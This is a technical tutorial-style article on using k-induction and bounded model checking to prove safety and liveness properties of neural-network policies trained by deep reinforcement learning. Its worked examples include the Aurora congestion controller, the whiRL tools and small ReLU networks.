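# k-Induction for Proving Unbounded-Horizon Properties of Systems Driven by Deep Reinforcement Learning

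## From checking a few decisions to checking all of them

k-Induction is a proof technique from formal verification, the part of computer science that establishes facts about a system by mathematical proof rather than by testing. With a finite amount of computation it can show that a system keeps to a rule in every run, however long the run lasts. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to systems under the control of a neural network that had learned its behaviour through deep reinforcement learning. In that kind of training the network picks actions in an environment, a numerical reward follows each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the rewards add up to more. The trained network is a *policy*: a function from an observed state to an action.

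A policy runs in a loop for as long as the system is on. Each action changes the environment, which then supplies the policy's next input. Checking the first k decisions, even for every possible input, therefore leaves decision k+1 unchecked. Bounded model checking, an older method, checks only those first k decisions, and k-induction starts with the same check.

### A question about one network

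The networks here consist of layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. For the input ⟨1, 1⟩, the first hidden layer computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, which ReLU turns into 4 and 0. The second hidden layer uses the 4 to compute −2·4 + 1 = −7, which becomes 0, and 3·4 − 3 = 9. The output neuron multiplies the 9 by −2 to get −18.

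In a *verification query*, a solver determines whether such a network N has an input x that satisfies both a precondition P(x) on the input and a postcondition Q(N(x)) on the output. By convention, Q describes the opposite of what the designer wants. To check that the toy network's output is always positive, one leaves P empty and sets Q to "the output is at most 0". The solver returns SAT with an example such as ⟨1, 1⟩, so the claim is false. If the claim were instead that the first hidden neuron is never negative, the solver would return UNSAT, because ReLU cannot produce a negative number. An UNSAT answer proves that no input satisfying P violates the claim, even when there are infinitely many such inputs.

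Checking every decision can take a lot of computing time. A ReLU neuron outputs either its input sum or 0, and once the solver has fixed which case holds for every neuron, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But n neurons allow 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers avoid trying most of them in practice, but the problem is NP-complete and the worst case remains exponential.

### A policy and its environment

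Checking a policy in use requires a description of how one input leads to the next. Amir and colleagues use a *transition system* ⟨S, I, T⟩, which consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states, and a relation T that holds between two states when the system can move from the first to the second in a single step. A state here is only the policy's input, not the whole physical situation. For example, a program that sends data over the Internet can measure delay and loss, but not how full the routers are or who else is sending.

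The policy is deterministic, so the same input always yields the same action. Many policies sample actions during training in order to explore, but Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that engineers commonly fix the choice to the most probable action in deployment. The environment need not be deterministic. Two situations with the same policy input can develop differently, so a state may have many successors, even infinitely many.

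Nobody can write down exactly how the Internet responds to a change in sending rate. So when Eliyahu and colleagues cannot make the transition relation T exact, they over-approximate it, which means T includes every move that can really happen and perhaps some that cannot. If no violation exists under this T, none exists in reality. However, a violation that the solver finds may contain an impossible move.

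### Aurora

The standard example in this literature is Aurora, a policy for Internet congestion control. Many senders share each link, and none of them knows how much capacity is free. Each must judge from the acknowledgements that come back how fast to send. Too fast, and packets queue up or vanish; too slow, and capacity goes to waste. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora in a simulator to make that judgement. Time runs in short intervals, and after each one the sender computes three statistics:

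- the *latency gradient*, the rate at which packet delay is rising or falling;
- the *latency ratio*, the mean delay in this interval divided by the lowest mean delay in any interval of the connection so far, which is never below 1;
- the *sending ratio*, packets sent divided by packets acknowledged. It is 1 when everything arrives and 2 when half of the packets go unacknowledged.

Aurora's input holds these statistics for the last 10 intervals, 30 numbers in all. It is a *sliding window*. At each step three new numbers replace the oldest three, so consecutive inputs share 27 of their 30 numbers. The output is a single number a. A positive a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + 0.025a, a negative a divides it by 1 − 0.025a, and zero leaves it unchanged. For example, an output of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5 per cent.

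The network used in the verification work differs slightly from the one Jay and colleagues built, which had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and used the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. The verification solver, Marabou, did not support tanh, so Eliyahu and colleagues switched to ReLU and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. Amir and colleagues describe the network in their own study as having a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, the same total in a different layout. Any proof about "Aurora" in this line of work therefore applies to a retrained variant of the original network. Partly because of this, Eliyahu and colleagues ask readers to treat their negative results with caution.

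A congestion controller has to work from any state, for instance after the route changes or another sender joins the link, so the verifiers treat every state as an initial state (I = S).

### Bad things and good things

Requirements on such a system come in two kinds. A *safety property* holds if the system never reaches a bad state. A *liveness property* holds if the system eventually reaches a good state, or keeps coming back to one.

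One situation on Aurora's links gives an example of both a safety and a liveness property. When the routers have almost no room to queue packets, excess packets are dropped instead of waiting, so delay stays low while losses are high. Eliyahu and colleagues define this situation as one where all ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios are at least 2. A state is bad if it meets these conditions and the output is not negative, which means that at least half of the traffic is being lost and the sender does not slow down. The safety property is that no bad state ever occurs, so the sender must slow down at once. The liveness property is that the sender cannot stay in bad states forever, though it may take some time to slow down.

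A finite run can violate a safety property by reaching a single bad state, but it cannot violate a liveness property, because a good state might still come later. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for a run that contains no good state and returns to a state it has already visited. If the environment repeats its responses, the system can repeat this loop forever without reaching a good state.

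### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking asks whether anything goes wrong within the first k states of a run. For a safety property with bad states B the query is:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

The solver must determine whether some sequence of k states starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation at each step, and includes a bad state. Solvers for neural networks expect a single network, so the tool *unrolls* the policy, placing k copies side by side and treating them as one large network. Eliyahu and colleagues show this on their toy network with k = 3, which gives a combined network with six inputs and three outputs. The precondition keeps all inputs between −1 and 1 and links the copies by requiring that, from one copy to the next, the inputs rise by at most ½ if the earlier output was positive and fall by at most ½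 if it was not. The designer wants every output to stay below 10, so the postcondition requires at least one output of 10 or more.

A SAT answer gives a concrete violation, which is genuine if T is exact. An UNSAT answer rules out violations in runs of up to k states, but not in longer ones. The same paper gives the example of a small transition system whose only bad state is the fourth state of a run. The query is UNSAT for k = 1, 2 and 3, and SAT for k = 4. The first three answers give no sign of the violation. Each increase in k also adds another copy of the network. Aurora at k = 10 has 480 ReLU neurons, and the worst-case number of combinations grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

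### What whiRL 1.0 could settle

Eliyahu and colleagues built this method into a tool, whiRL, which later papers call whiRL 1.0. They used it to check four requirements for Aurora. "Excellent conditions" means that the latency figures lie in the same narrow ranges as above and every sending ratio equals 1. "Heavy loss" means the lossy situation just described.

| Requirement | Kind | Result with whiRL 1.0 |
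|---|---|---|
| Under excellent conditions, eventually change the rate | Liveness | No violation for any k up to 10 |
| Under excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Liveness | Violated, at k = 2 |
| Under heavy loss, lower the rate at once | Safety | Violated, at k = 1 |
| Under heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | Liveness | No violation for k up to 8; no answer within 24 hours for k = 9 and 10 |

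In the violation of "eventually raise", the policy keeps cutting its rate on a good link until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. In the violation of "lower at once", it outputs 0 while losses are high and fluctuating. Later work disputes some of these results. Amir and colleagues report a proof of "eventually raise", and *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) reports that "eventually lower" is false.

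The two "no violation" rows show the method's limits. For "eventually lower", the queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours at 7 and 8, so raising k further was impractical and would not have produced a proof anyway. A search that stops at 10 would miss a loop of length 11, and a search of any depth would miss an infinite run that never revisits a state. Such runs are possible because Aurora's inputs are real numbers, and Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect them.

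The same limit applied to Pensieve, a learned policy that picks the resolution of each chunk of a streaming video. Checks with k up to 8 found no case in which Pensieve kept choosing high resolutions on a very poor connection. Each chunk lasts four seconds and the first is already downloaded at the start, so k = 8 covers a 36-second clip.

Bounded model checking can prove properties in some cases, although Amir and colleagues say in the slides for their conference talk that it can never prove that a property holds. If every run ends within k steps, an UNSAT answer at depth k is a full proof. If every state is initial, as with Aurora, a safety property about single states needs only k = 1, because any bad state would be a violation at the start of some run. So for Aurora, the open questions are about liveness.

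Zangooei and colleagues object that whiRL and similar tools check only "point properties", which are claims about the surroundings of one hand-picked input. The label fits the excellent-conditions requirements well and the heavy-loss ones less well, because the latter allow any sending ratio of 2 or more. Still, Eliyahu and colleagues concede that the choice of boundaries at 0.01 and 1.01 is fairly ad hoc, and even a proof for runs of any length applies only to the conditions that the property specifies.

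k-Induction keeps the unrolled copies and the transition relation but changes where the sequence may begin. Bounded model checking still handles the first k states of every run, and this part is the *base case*. A second query, the *inductive step*, lets k consecutive states begin anywhere, whether or not a real run ever gets there, requires all of them to meet the property, and asks whether a state that breaks it can come next. Suppose the solver returns UNSAT to both. A run that went wrong would contain a first bad state. The base case excludes it from the first k positions, and the inductive step excludes it from every later one, because the k states just before it would all have met the property. Two finite queries then cover runs of any length. If the inductive step comes back SAT, the matter stays open: the sequence that the solver found may start from a state that the system never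 reaches, and the usual response is to try again with a larger k.

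## Proving that a bad state is never reached

Let P(x) now mean that state x meets the property. (Earlier, P stood for a precondition on a network's input.) A state is good if P holds in it and bad if P fails, and a safety property claims that every state of every run is good. To prove it, one picks a number k and sends the solver two queries. The base case is the bounded model checking query again:

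∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (¬P(x₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(xₖ))

The inductive step drops the initial condition and adds one more state at the end:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ₊₁)

Throughout, k is the number of consecutive good states that the inductive step assumes. The base case therefore contains k states and the inductive step contains k + 1. With k = 1 the method is ordinary induction, which requires proving that every initial state is good and that no transition leads from a good state to a bad one.

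### Why two UNSAT answers cover every run

If both answers are UNSAT, no run contains a bad state, by the earlier argument about the first bad state. Suppose some run did contain one, and call the first xₘ. If m is at most k, the first k states of the run satisfy the base-case formula. If m is greater than k, xₘ and the k states just before it satisfy the inductive-step formula. Either way, one of the two formulas is satisfiable, which contradicts its UNSAT answer.

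The slides *Temporal Induction and SAT-Solving* (Sörensson, 2010) illustrate k-induction for k = 3. The base case shows that states 1, 2 and 3 are good. The induction step then proves that state 4 is good from states 1 to 3, that state 5 is good from states 2 to 4, and so on for every later state.

The base case above can miss a violation because it looks only for full chains of k states. If a bad state at position 2 has no successor, no chain of five states passes through it, so at k = 5 the solver returns UNSAT even though the violation exists. Een and Sörensson (2003) warn of this in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, avoid it by assuming that every state has a successor. Where runs can end, one can instead pose a separate base query for each length from 1 to k.

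### An example with one neuron

Take a network with one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output, which computes

N(x) = 2 + 9·ReLU(1 − x).

The state is a single number x, and the environment feeds the network's output back in as the next state, so x′ = N(x). Runs start anywhere from 2 to 5. The property P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 10.

Any x of 1 or more goes to 2, because 1 − x is zero or negative and ReLU turns it into 0. Any x below 1 goes to 11 − 9x, which grows as x falls. Every run starts between 2 and 5, so it moves to 2 and stays there. The property is therefore true, and it remains to check whether the two queries can prove it.

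With k = 1, the base case is UNSAT because every initial state lies between 0 and 10. The inductive step checks for an x₁ between 0 and 10 whose successor falls outside that range. Every x₁ with 0 ≤ x₁ < 1/9 qualifies; for example, N(0) = 11. The solver therefore returns SAT, but the counterexample is spurious because no run reaches any of these states.

With k = 2 the step has three states, x₁, x₂ and x₃. As before, x₃ can be bad only if x₂ is below 1/9. But x₂ is now the successor of x₁, and every successor is at least 2 because ReLU never returns a negative number. So x₃ equals 2, which is good, and the step is UNSAT. The base case is also UNSAT, since x₁ is between 2 and 5 and x₂ is 2. Together, the two results prove the property for runs of any length.

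The query for k = 2 needs two copies of the network, one to produce x₂ and one to produce x₃. Here P depends only on the state, so x₃ needs no copy of its own. If the property also involves the action, as Aurora's properties do, the last state needs a copy too, and the inductive step takes k + 1 copies.

The same network shows why the base case is necessary. If runs can instead start anywhere from 0 to 5, the inductive step at k = 2 remains UNSAT because it does not mention the initial states. But the run that starts at 0 goes to 11 and violates the property at its second state. The inductive step rules out a bad state after two good ones, and this run has only one good state before the bad one.

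Checking only the initial states would not be enough either, because every number from 0 to 5 is good. The base case has to cover as many states as the step assumes, and at k = 2 it finds the run 0, 11. Without the base case, a false property can appear proved even at k = 1. Suppose the starting range is the original 2 to 5 and the property is 1 ≤ x ≤ 4. Every state that satisfies the property goes to 2, so the step is UNSAT, but a run that starts at 5 violates the property in its first state.

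### What a larger k adds

Raising k from 1 to 2 put one more state in front of the old query. This ruled out the old counterexample, which began at 0, because 0 has no predecessor. The extra copy of the network in effect added the constraint that x is at least 2 after any transition. One could instead write this constraint into the property by hand and prove 2 ≤ x ≤ 10. Ordinary induction then succeeds because all initial states are in this range and every number in it goes to 2.

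de Moura, Rueß and Sorea (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, note that any k-induction proof can become an ordinary induction proof of a stronger property. One way to see this is to define Pₖ(x) to mean that x is good and that every state the system can reach from x within k − 1 steps is good too. Pₖ is at least as strong as P. If both k-induction queries are UNSAT, Pₖ is an inductive invariant, for two reasons:

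- Every initial state meets Pₖ, because the base case has established that the first k states of every run are good.
- Every transition preserves Pₖ. Suppose that x₁ meets it and x₂ follows x₁. Continue from x₂ in any way to x₃, …, xₖ₊₁. The states x₁ to xₖ are good because x₁ meets Pₖ, and the UNSAT step then makes xₖ₊₁ good as well. So x₂ meets Pₖ.

In the example, P₂ requires both x and N(x) to lie between 0 and 10, which means 1/9 ≤ x ≤ 10. This condition is weaker than 2 ≤ x ≤ 10, but it is still inductive because N maps every number in that range to a number between 2 and 10. An inductive invariant only has to exclude bad states and the states that lead to them.

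If P holds in exactly the reachable states, k = 1 is enough, because every successor of a reachable state is reachable. Sheeran and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit ring counter, a circuit that passes a single 1 around three positions. Of its eight possible states, it visits only the three in which exactly one bit is 1. The property "exactly one bit is 1" can therefore be proved with k = 1, whereas checking every non-repeating path from the initial state requires unrolling until no such path is left.

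Ordinary induction on a stronger property would also work, but k-induction has two advantages. First, nobody has to invent the stronger property. Second, k-induction fits the form of a verification query, which can only search for *some* input that meets its constraints. Pₖ makes a claim about *every* continuation from x, so it can't be stated directly in such a query. k-Induction instead encodes one continuation and assumes that the states along it are good.

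Increasing k can reduce the need to strengthen the property, but it makes the query larger. De Moura and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Bakery protocol, which keeps two programs from using a shared resource at once. With k = 1, they had to strengthen the property three times, adding four clauses each time. With k = 3, they had to strengthen it only once. They leave open how best to balance a larger k against more strengthening. For neural policies, increasing k takes more computation than strengthening the property, so the strengthening is chosen by hand.

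The right k is usually unknown in advance. A tool runs the base case and stops if it finds a genuine violation. Otherwise it runs the step and stops if the step is UNSAT, which proves the property. If neither check settles the question, it raises k by 1 and repeats. A step that is UNSAT at k is also UNSAT at k + 1, because if k + 1 good states could lead to a bad one, so could the last k of them.

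Sheeran and colleagues nevertheless advise against always starting from the smallest k. In their experience, the steps that fail take much longer than the one that finally succeeds, so they prefer to choose a starting k based on the system's structure.

### Forbidding repeated states

Sometimes no increase in k helps, even in a tiny system. De Moura and colleagues give an example with four states, q₁ to q₄, where q₄ is the bad state and no run reaches q₃ or q₄. State q₃ has two transitions, one to itself and one to q₄. For any k, the solver can start in q₃, follow the loop until it has k good states, and then move to q₄, so the step is SAT.

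The *simple-path constraint* removes such answers by requiring all states in the step to be different:

xᵢ ≠ xⱼ for all 1 ≤ i < j ≤ k

It does not need to mention xₖ₊₁, which is bad while the others are good and so differs from them automatically.

Requiring the states in the induction step to be distinct does not weaken the proof. If a run to a bad state visits some state twice, removing the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter run to the same bad state. A shortest run to a bad state therefore never repeats a state, so its last k + 1 states are all distinct. Een and Sörensson generalize this by allowing the induction step to assume any condition that a shortest violation must meet. The argument also works for a policy whose state leaves out hidden facts, such as how full the routers are, because it concerns only the transition system, which already allows every response that any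 hidden situation could produce.

For a system with finitely many states, requiring all states in the sequence to be different makes the method *complete*, meaning it always ends with the right answer, given enough time and memory. If the system has N states, no sequence can contain N + 1 different ones, so the step is UNSAT by k = N at the latest. If the property is true, the base case is also UNSAT and the proof succeeds. If it is false, the base case finds the violation once k is large enough.

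N can be enormous, so the guarantee has little practical value unless the step succeeds much earlier. TU Graz's *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), a set of lecture slides, shows how much work induction can save with the example of a counter i that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after it reaches n. The claim is that i is always less than n + 1. Exploring every non-repeating path from the start means unrolling through all n + 1 values, which is infeasible if n is a trillion. The inductive step succeeds at k = 1, because a counter that is at most n either equals n and returns to 0, or is smaller than n and goes up to at most n.

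The constraint also makes the query larger, because the number of pairs of states that must differ grows with the square of k, from 45 at k = 10 to 4,950 at k = 100. Een and Sörensson add these pairs only when needed. Their tool first solves the step without any, then forbids the particular repeated states it finds in the answer and tries again. In their experiments this was generally faster. A stricter condition would require each sequence to be a *shortest* path between its two ends, which can lower the necessary k considerably. But expressing that no shorter path exists requires more than plain "is there an input" queries, and Sheeran and colleagues did not try it in their experiments.

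### Why real-valued states break the guarantee

The completeness argument depends on running out of different states, which in general never happens when a policy's inputs are real numbers. De Moura and colleagues point out that integers are enough to cause the problem. A counter that starts at 0 and always goes up by 2 never equals 3, but no value of k is large enough to prove it, because the solver can start from an odd number arbitrarily far below 3.

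k-Induction with the simple-path constraint is complete if and only if there is an upper limit on the length of sequences of distinct states. Such a limit can exist even when the state space is infinite. In the one-neuron example, a start below 1 leads to a number greater than 2, then to 2, and then to 2 again. No sequence has more than three distinct states, so with the constraint, k = 3 is enough to prove any true property of that system.

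The limit can also come from treating similar states as equal. De Moura and colleagues do this for timed automata, which are state machines with real-valued clocks. They divide the clock readings into a finite number of regions, each containing readings that behave alike. Treating a path as repeating itself when it enters the same region twice restores completeness.

Aurora has no such limit under plain equality. The computer network supplies three new measurements at each step, and even the band from −0.01 to 0.01 contains infinitely many values. If the solver may not reuse a state, it can choose one that differs in the ninth decimal place. Amir and colleagues therefore give whiRL 2.0 a time limit, so that it can stop without finding a proof or a violation.

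### Where the rule comes from

The method grew out of circuit checking in Sweden, where engineers had used SAT solvers since 1989, mostly for safety-critical systems such as railway control. A SAT solver determines whether a formula over true/false variables has a solution. According to Sheeran's lecture slides, *SAT-based verification*, Gunnar Stålmarck invented the basic complete method during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits.

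Sheeran and colleagues published k-induction in 2000 under the name induction with depth. A report of its use had already appeared, but they noted that the literature lacked a proper account of the method. They used it to check that optimised circuits from the chip maker Xilinx matched their specifications. One of these was a 1,000-bit counter that visits only 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the proof took 44 seconds. Most of their examples needed only a small depth, which they found somewhat surprising. However, adding three pipeline stages to an 11-bit counter raised the depth to 10 and the time to almost nine minutes.

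Een and Sörensson, who call the method temporal induction, then made it faster by letting the solver keep what it had learned at one depth for use at the next. They compared their tool with three established model checkers on 158 problems, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. It solved 92, while the best of the others solved 131. But it solved six that none of the others could, so the method was a useful complement to them. The inductive step usually took longer than the base case. The depth ranged from 4 to 259 among the harder properties they proved.

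The more important step for neural policies came from de Moura and colleagues, also in 2003, who replaced true/false variables with constraints such as linear arithmetic so that a system could have infinitely many states. They succeeded on seven systems, including timed automata and communication protocols, with k between 1 and 6, although two of the systems also needed a strengthened property. Attempts to apply k-induction to software came later, and Gadelha, Ismail and Cordeiro describe the first ones as "only recent" in *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*.

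These works count k differently, so their values are easy to misread. Sheeran and colleagues start from depth 0, as do Een and Sörensson. In whiRL 2.0, k is the number of states in the query. Each state includes the policy's output, so k is also the number of network copies. Amir and colleagues write out the formula only for liveness properties and say that safety has "a similar encoding". If safety queries count states the same way, a safety step with k states has k − 1 good states and one bad one.

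| Source | Ordinary induction | The proof for N(x) = 2 + 9·ReLU(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| de Moura and colleagues, Sörensson | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | depth 0 | depth 1 |
| Een and Sörensson | n = 0 | n = 1 |
| Amir and colleagues (whiRL 2.0) | k = 2 | k = 3 |

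## Proving that a good state keeps recurring

A liveness property allows bad states as long as a good one eventually occurs. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a learned scheduler for a computing cluster, where every waiting job should eventually run. Let G(x) now mean that state x is good. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) defines a violation as an infinite run in which no state is good.

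Amir and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which good states must keep recurring. A run violates the property if all its states are bad from some point on. The two definitions agree when every state is an initial state, as with Aurora, because the rest of a run after any point is then itself a run and must also contain a good state.

To prove such a property, whiRL 2.0 sends the solver a single query:

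∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The solver looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If the answer is UNSAT, no run can have more than k − 1 bad states in a row. This is a stronger guarantee than liveness, which sets no time limit on the next good state. whiRL 2.0's proofs about Aurora, at k = 2 and k = 5, therefore show that at most one and four bad states, respectively, can occur in a row.

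The query needs no separate base case. Unlike the inductive step for safety, it assumes nothing about earlier states, and it covers runs from every state, including the initial ones. As with safety, if the query is UNSAT at k, it is also UNSAT at every larger k.

### A policy with two observations

Take a policy whose input is the last two observations, a and then b, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

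d − ReLU(a − b),

where d is a constant, and a positive output is good. The next observation c can be any number from 0 to 1, so the state (a, b) can move to (b, c) for any such c. Every state is initial. If d is positive, a state is bad exactly when the observation has just dropped by d or more.

With d = 0.6, one bad state is possible, such as (1, 0). Two bad states in a row would need two drops of at least 0.6, or 1.2 in total, but the observations span an interval of length 1. The query is therefore UNSAT at k = 2, so at least one of any two consecutive outputs is positive.

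With d = 0.3, the observations 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 give three bad states in a row: (1, 0.7), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1). A fourth would need a total drop of at least 1.2, so the query is SAT at k = 3 and UNSAT at k = 4. In general, k bad states in a row need a total drop of at least kd, so the query becomes UNSAT once kd exceeds 1. The property is true for every positive d, but at d = 0.01 the proof takes 101 copies of the network.

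With d = 0 the output is never positive, so every state is bad. For example, if every observation is 0.5, the policy stays in the state (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0 forever. The query is SAT for every k, so raising k never gives a conclusive answer.

At k = 3 the solver returns SAT both for d = 0.3, where the property is true, and for d = 0, where it is false. So a SAT answer does not refute liveness, even if the bad stretch starts in an initial state and T is exact.

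### Refuting liveness with one copy of the network

Refuting liveness requires a bad run that never ends, and the simplest one repeats a bad state that can follow itself. Such states are easy to find when the state is a sliding window of the last t observations. Suppose that the next observation can be any value in a fixed box (a range for each measurement), whatever the policy does. If the window holds t copies of one observation v from the box, dropping the oldest copy and adding another v leaves the window unchanged, so this state can be its own successor.

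The solver then only needs to look for a v in the box with ¬G(v, …, v). The query uses one copy of the network, with all t observations constrained to be equal. For Aurora, this reduces the 30 inputs to three free numbers, or two under excellent conditions, where the sending ratio is fixed at 1. If the solver finds such a v, the liveness property is false for the transition system. In the example above, the output on a constant history is d, so the test refutes the property when d is 0 and finds nothing when d is positive.

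An UNSAT answer proves nothing, because a violation may move through several states. Change the output to

d − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a),

which is d minus the distance between a and b, and let d = 0.3. Every constant history now gives 0.3, which is good. But if the observations alternate between 0 and 1, the output is −0.7 every time. This violation loops through two states, and finding it takes two copies of the network. A history that repeats every p observations takes p copies.

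A constant history can also be impossible in practice, since T usually over-approximates the environment. A sender that keeps raising its rate on a congested link is unlikely to measure the same loss every time, but one that holds its rate might. The action that comes with v therefore matters when judging whether the violation is real. The test also doesn't work if the state includes a counter, such as the number of video chunks that Pensieve still has to download, because then no state repeats, even if the policy's behaviour does.

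The same test can expose an error in a published proof. If a proof of a liveness property is correct at any k, no constant history in the box can be bad, and one small query can check this. The check is useful for Aurora, where two tools give conflicting results.

### From counters and loops to k bad states

Amir and colleagues describe their query as k-induction in the spirit of *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002). Biere and colleagues wanted to check liveness in finite-state systems with tools that could only handle safety. An infinite run of such a system must eventually revisit a state, so if a violation exists, there is one shaped like a lasso, with some initial steps followed by a loop that repeats forever.

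Their first translation adds a step counter to the system and a flag that records whether a good state has occurred. For a system with N states, the liveness property becomes the safety property that the flag is set by the time the counter reaches N. If it isn't, the run has revisited a state without meeting a good one and can repeat that loop forever. Their example system cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and has an unreachable fifth state, −1, which is the only good one. The flag is still unset after five steps, so the liveness property is false. Biere and colleagues included this translation only as an illustration, because it always takes N steps.

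The paper's main contribution is the second translation, in which the system may save a copy of its current state once, at any moment. From then on, the tool compares each new state with the copy. If a new state matches the copy and no good state has occurred along the way, the property is violated.

The loop search in whiRL 1.0, which Kazak and colleagues had already used for learned policies, resembles this second translation. The query in whiRL 2.0 is closer to the counter, but it replaces N with a k found by trial and lets the k states begin anywhere, so it covers every stretch of a run.

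whiRL 1.0 already had a nearly identical query. Because a counter in the state prevents loops, Eliyahu and colleagues defined "bounded liveness", where the solver looks for a path from an initial state that ends in a chosen number of consecutive bad states. If every state is initial and every state on the path is bad, this is the whiRL 2.0 query. For a system like Aurora, an UNSAT answer proves liveness itself, although they presented the query as a relaxation of liveness.

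Some systems are required to settle eventually, meaning that all states are good from some point on. Claessen and Sörensson point out in *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* that limiting the time does not work for this requirement, even in a finite system. For example, a system might stay in a good state for any length of time, pass through one bad state, and then remain good forever. It always settles, but no fixed k limits how long that takes. Their algorithm instead limits the number of bad states in a run, which is one in this example. The whiRL 2.0 query suits requirements like "the sender must keep responding", but not "the sender must converge".

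### What happens if the query forbids repeated states

The simple-path constraint does no harm in a safety proof. In a liveness violation, however, the repetition can be the violation itself.

The liveness formula in Reinfier, the verification tool of Yang and colleagues, includes the condition xᵢ ≠ xⱼ for every pair of states. It expresses the property that every run without repeated states contains a good state. Yang and colleagues describe detecting bad cycles as optional, but if a user omits this step, either answer from the tool can be misleading.

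The query with the no-repeat condition can be UNSAT even when the liveness property is false. For example, every run of the one-neuron network from the safety section, N(x) = 2 + 9·ReLU(1 − x), starts between 2 and 5, moves to 2 and stays there. If a state is good when it is greater than 3, every run is bad from its second state onwards, so the property is false. But the query is UNSAT at k = 3, because the second and third states are both 2 and so no run starts with three different bad states. The loop search finds the violation at k = 2, since 2 leads to 2.

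A SAT answer is also inconclusive. In the two-observation example with d = 0.3, the three bad states at k = 3 are all different, so they meet the condition. But the property is true, and the plain query proves it at k = 4.

| Query | Condition on repetition | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazak and colleagues, Eliyahu and colleagues | The last state equals an earlier one | Liveness is false, if T is exact | No bad loop within k states of a run's start |
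| Yang and colleagues without cycle detection | No state repeats | Undecided | Undecided, as a bad loop may exist |
| Amir and colleagues | None | Undecided | Liveness is true, with at most k − 1 bad states in a row |

Splitting the search this way can still be useful if a tool runs both parts. Any chain of k bad states either consists of k different states or contains a loop, so if neither kind exists from any start, the plain query is UNSAT too. The split helps because finding a loop refutes the property, while the plain query would only return SAT again at the next k. In a finite system where every state is initial, one of the two searches must eventually settle the question, because there are only finitely many different states.

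### When some k is certain to work

Real-valued observations remove that guarantee, because a violation can then go on forever without a loop. The two-observation policy is an example when d = 0 and an output of 0 now also counts as good. A state is then bad when the observation has just fallen by any amount. The observations 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on fall forever, so the property is false. But a sequence of falling numbers never returns to an earlier value, so the loop search is UNSAT at every k.

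Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, warn that in an infinite system even a true property may have no bound that covers all runs, in which case no k would be large enough for whiRL 2.0. For many learned policies this cannot happen. None of the works discussed so far makes the following argument, which applies a standard fact about closed and bounded sets, known as compactness. It needs three conditions:

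- The set of states is bounded and closed. In other words, every measurement has a finite range that includes its end points.
- The transition relation and the set of bad states are closed. If a sequence of allowed transitions converges, its limit is also an allowed transition, and a limit of bad states is bad.
- Every state is initial.

Under these conditions, if the liveness property is true, the query is UNSAT for some finite k.

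To prove this, suppose that the query is SAT for every k. For each k, take one chain of k bad states. In a closed and bounded set, every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set, so we can choose infinitely many chains whose first states converge to some state y₁. From those, we can choose infinitely many whose second states converge to some y₂, and continuing in this way gives y₃, y₄ and so on. Each yᵢ is bad because it is a limit of bad states, and each pair (yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is an allowed transition because it is a limit of allowed transitions. So y₁, y₂, … is an infinite run with no good state, and it starts in an initial state because all states are initial. This run violates the property. Therefore, if the property is true, the query is UNSAT for some k.

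ReLU networks fit these conditions well because their output varies continuously with the input. If "good" means a positive output, the bad states, those with an output of at most 0, form a closed set. A sliding window whose next observation can be any point in a box, including its boundary, has a closed transition relation. Some relations depend on the sign of the action, such as "inputs rise after a positive output and fall otherwise". These are not closed where the output is exactly 0, but allowing both responses there makes them closed. This change only adds transitions, so a proof for the enlarged system also covers the original.

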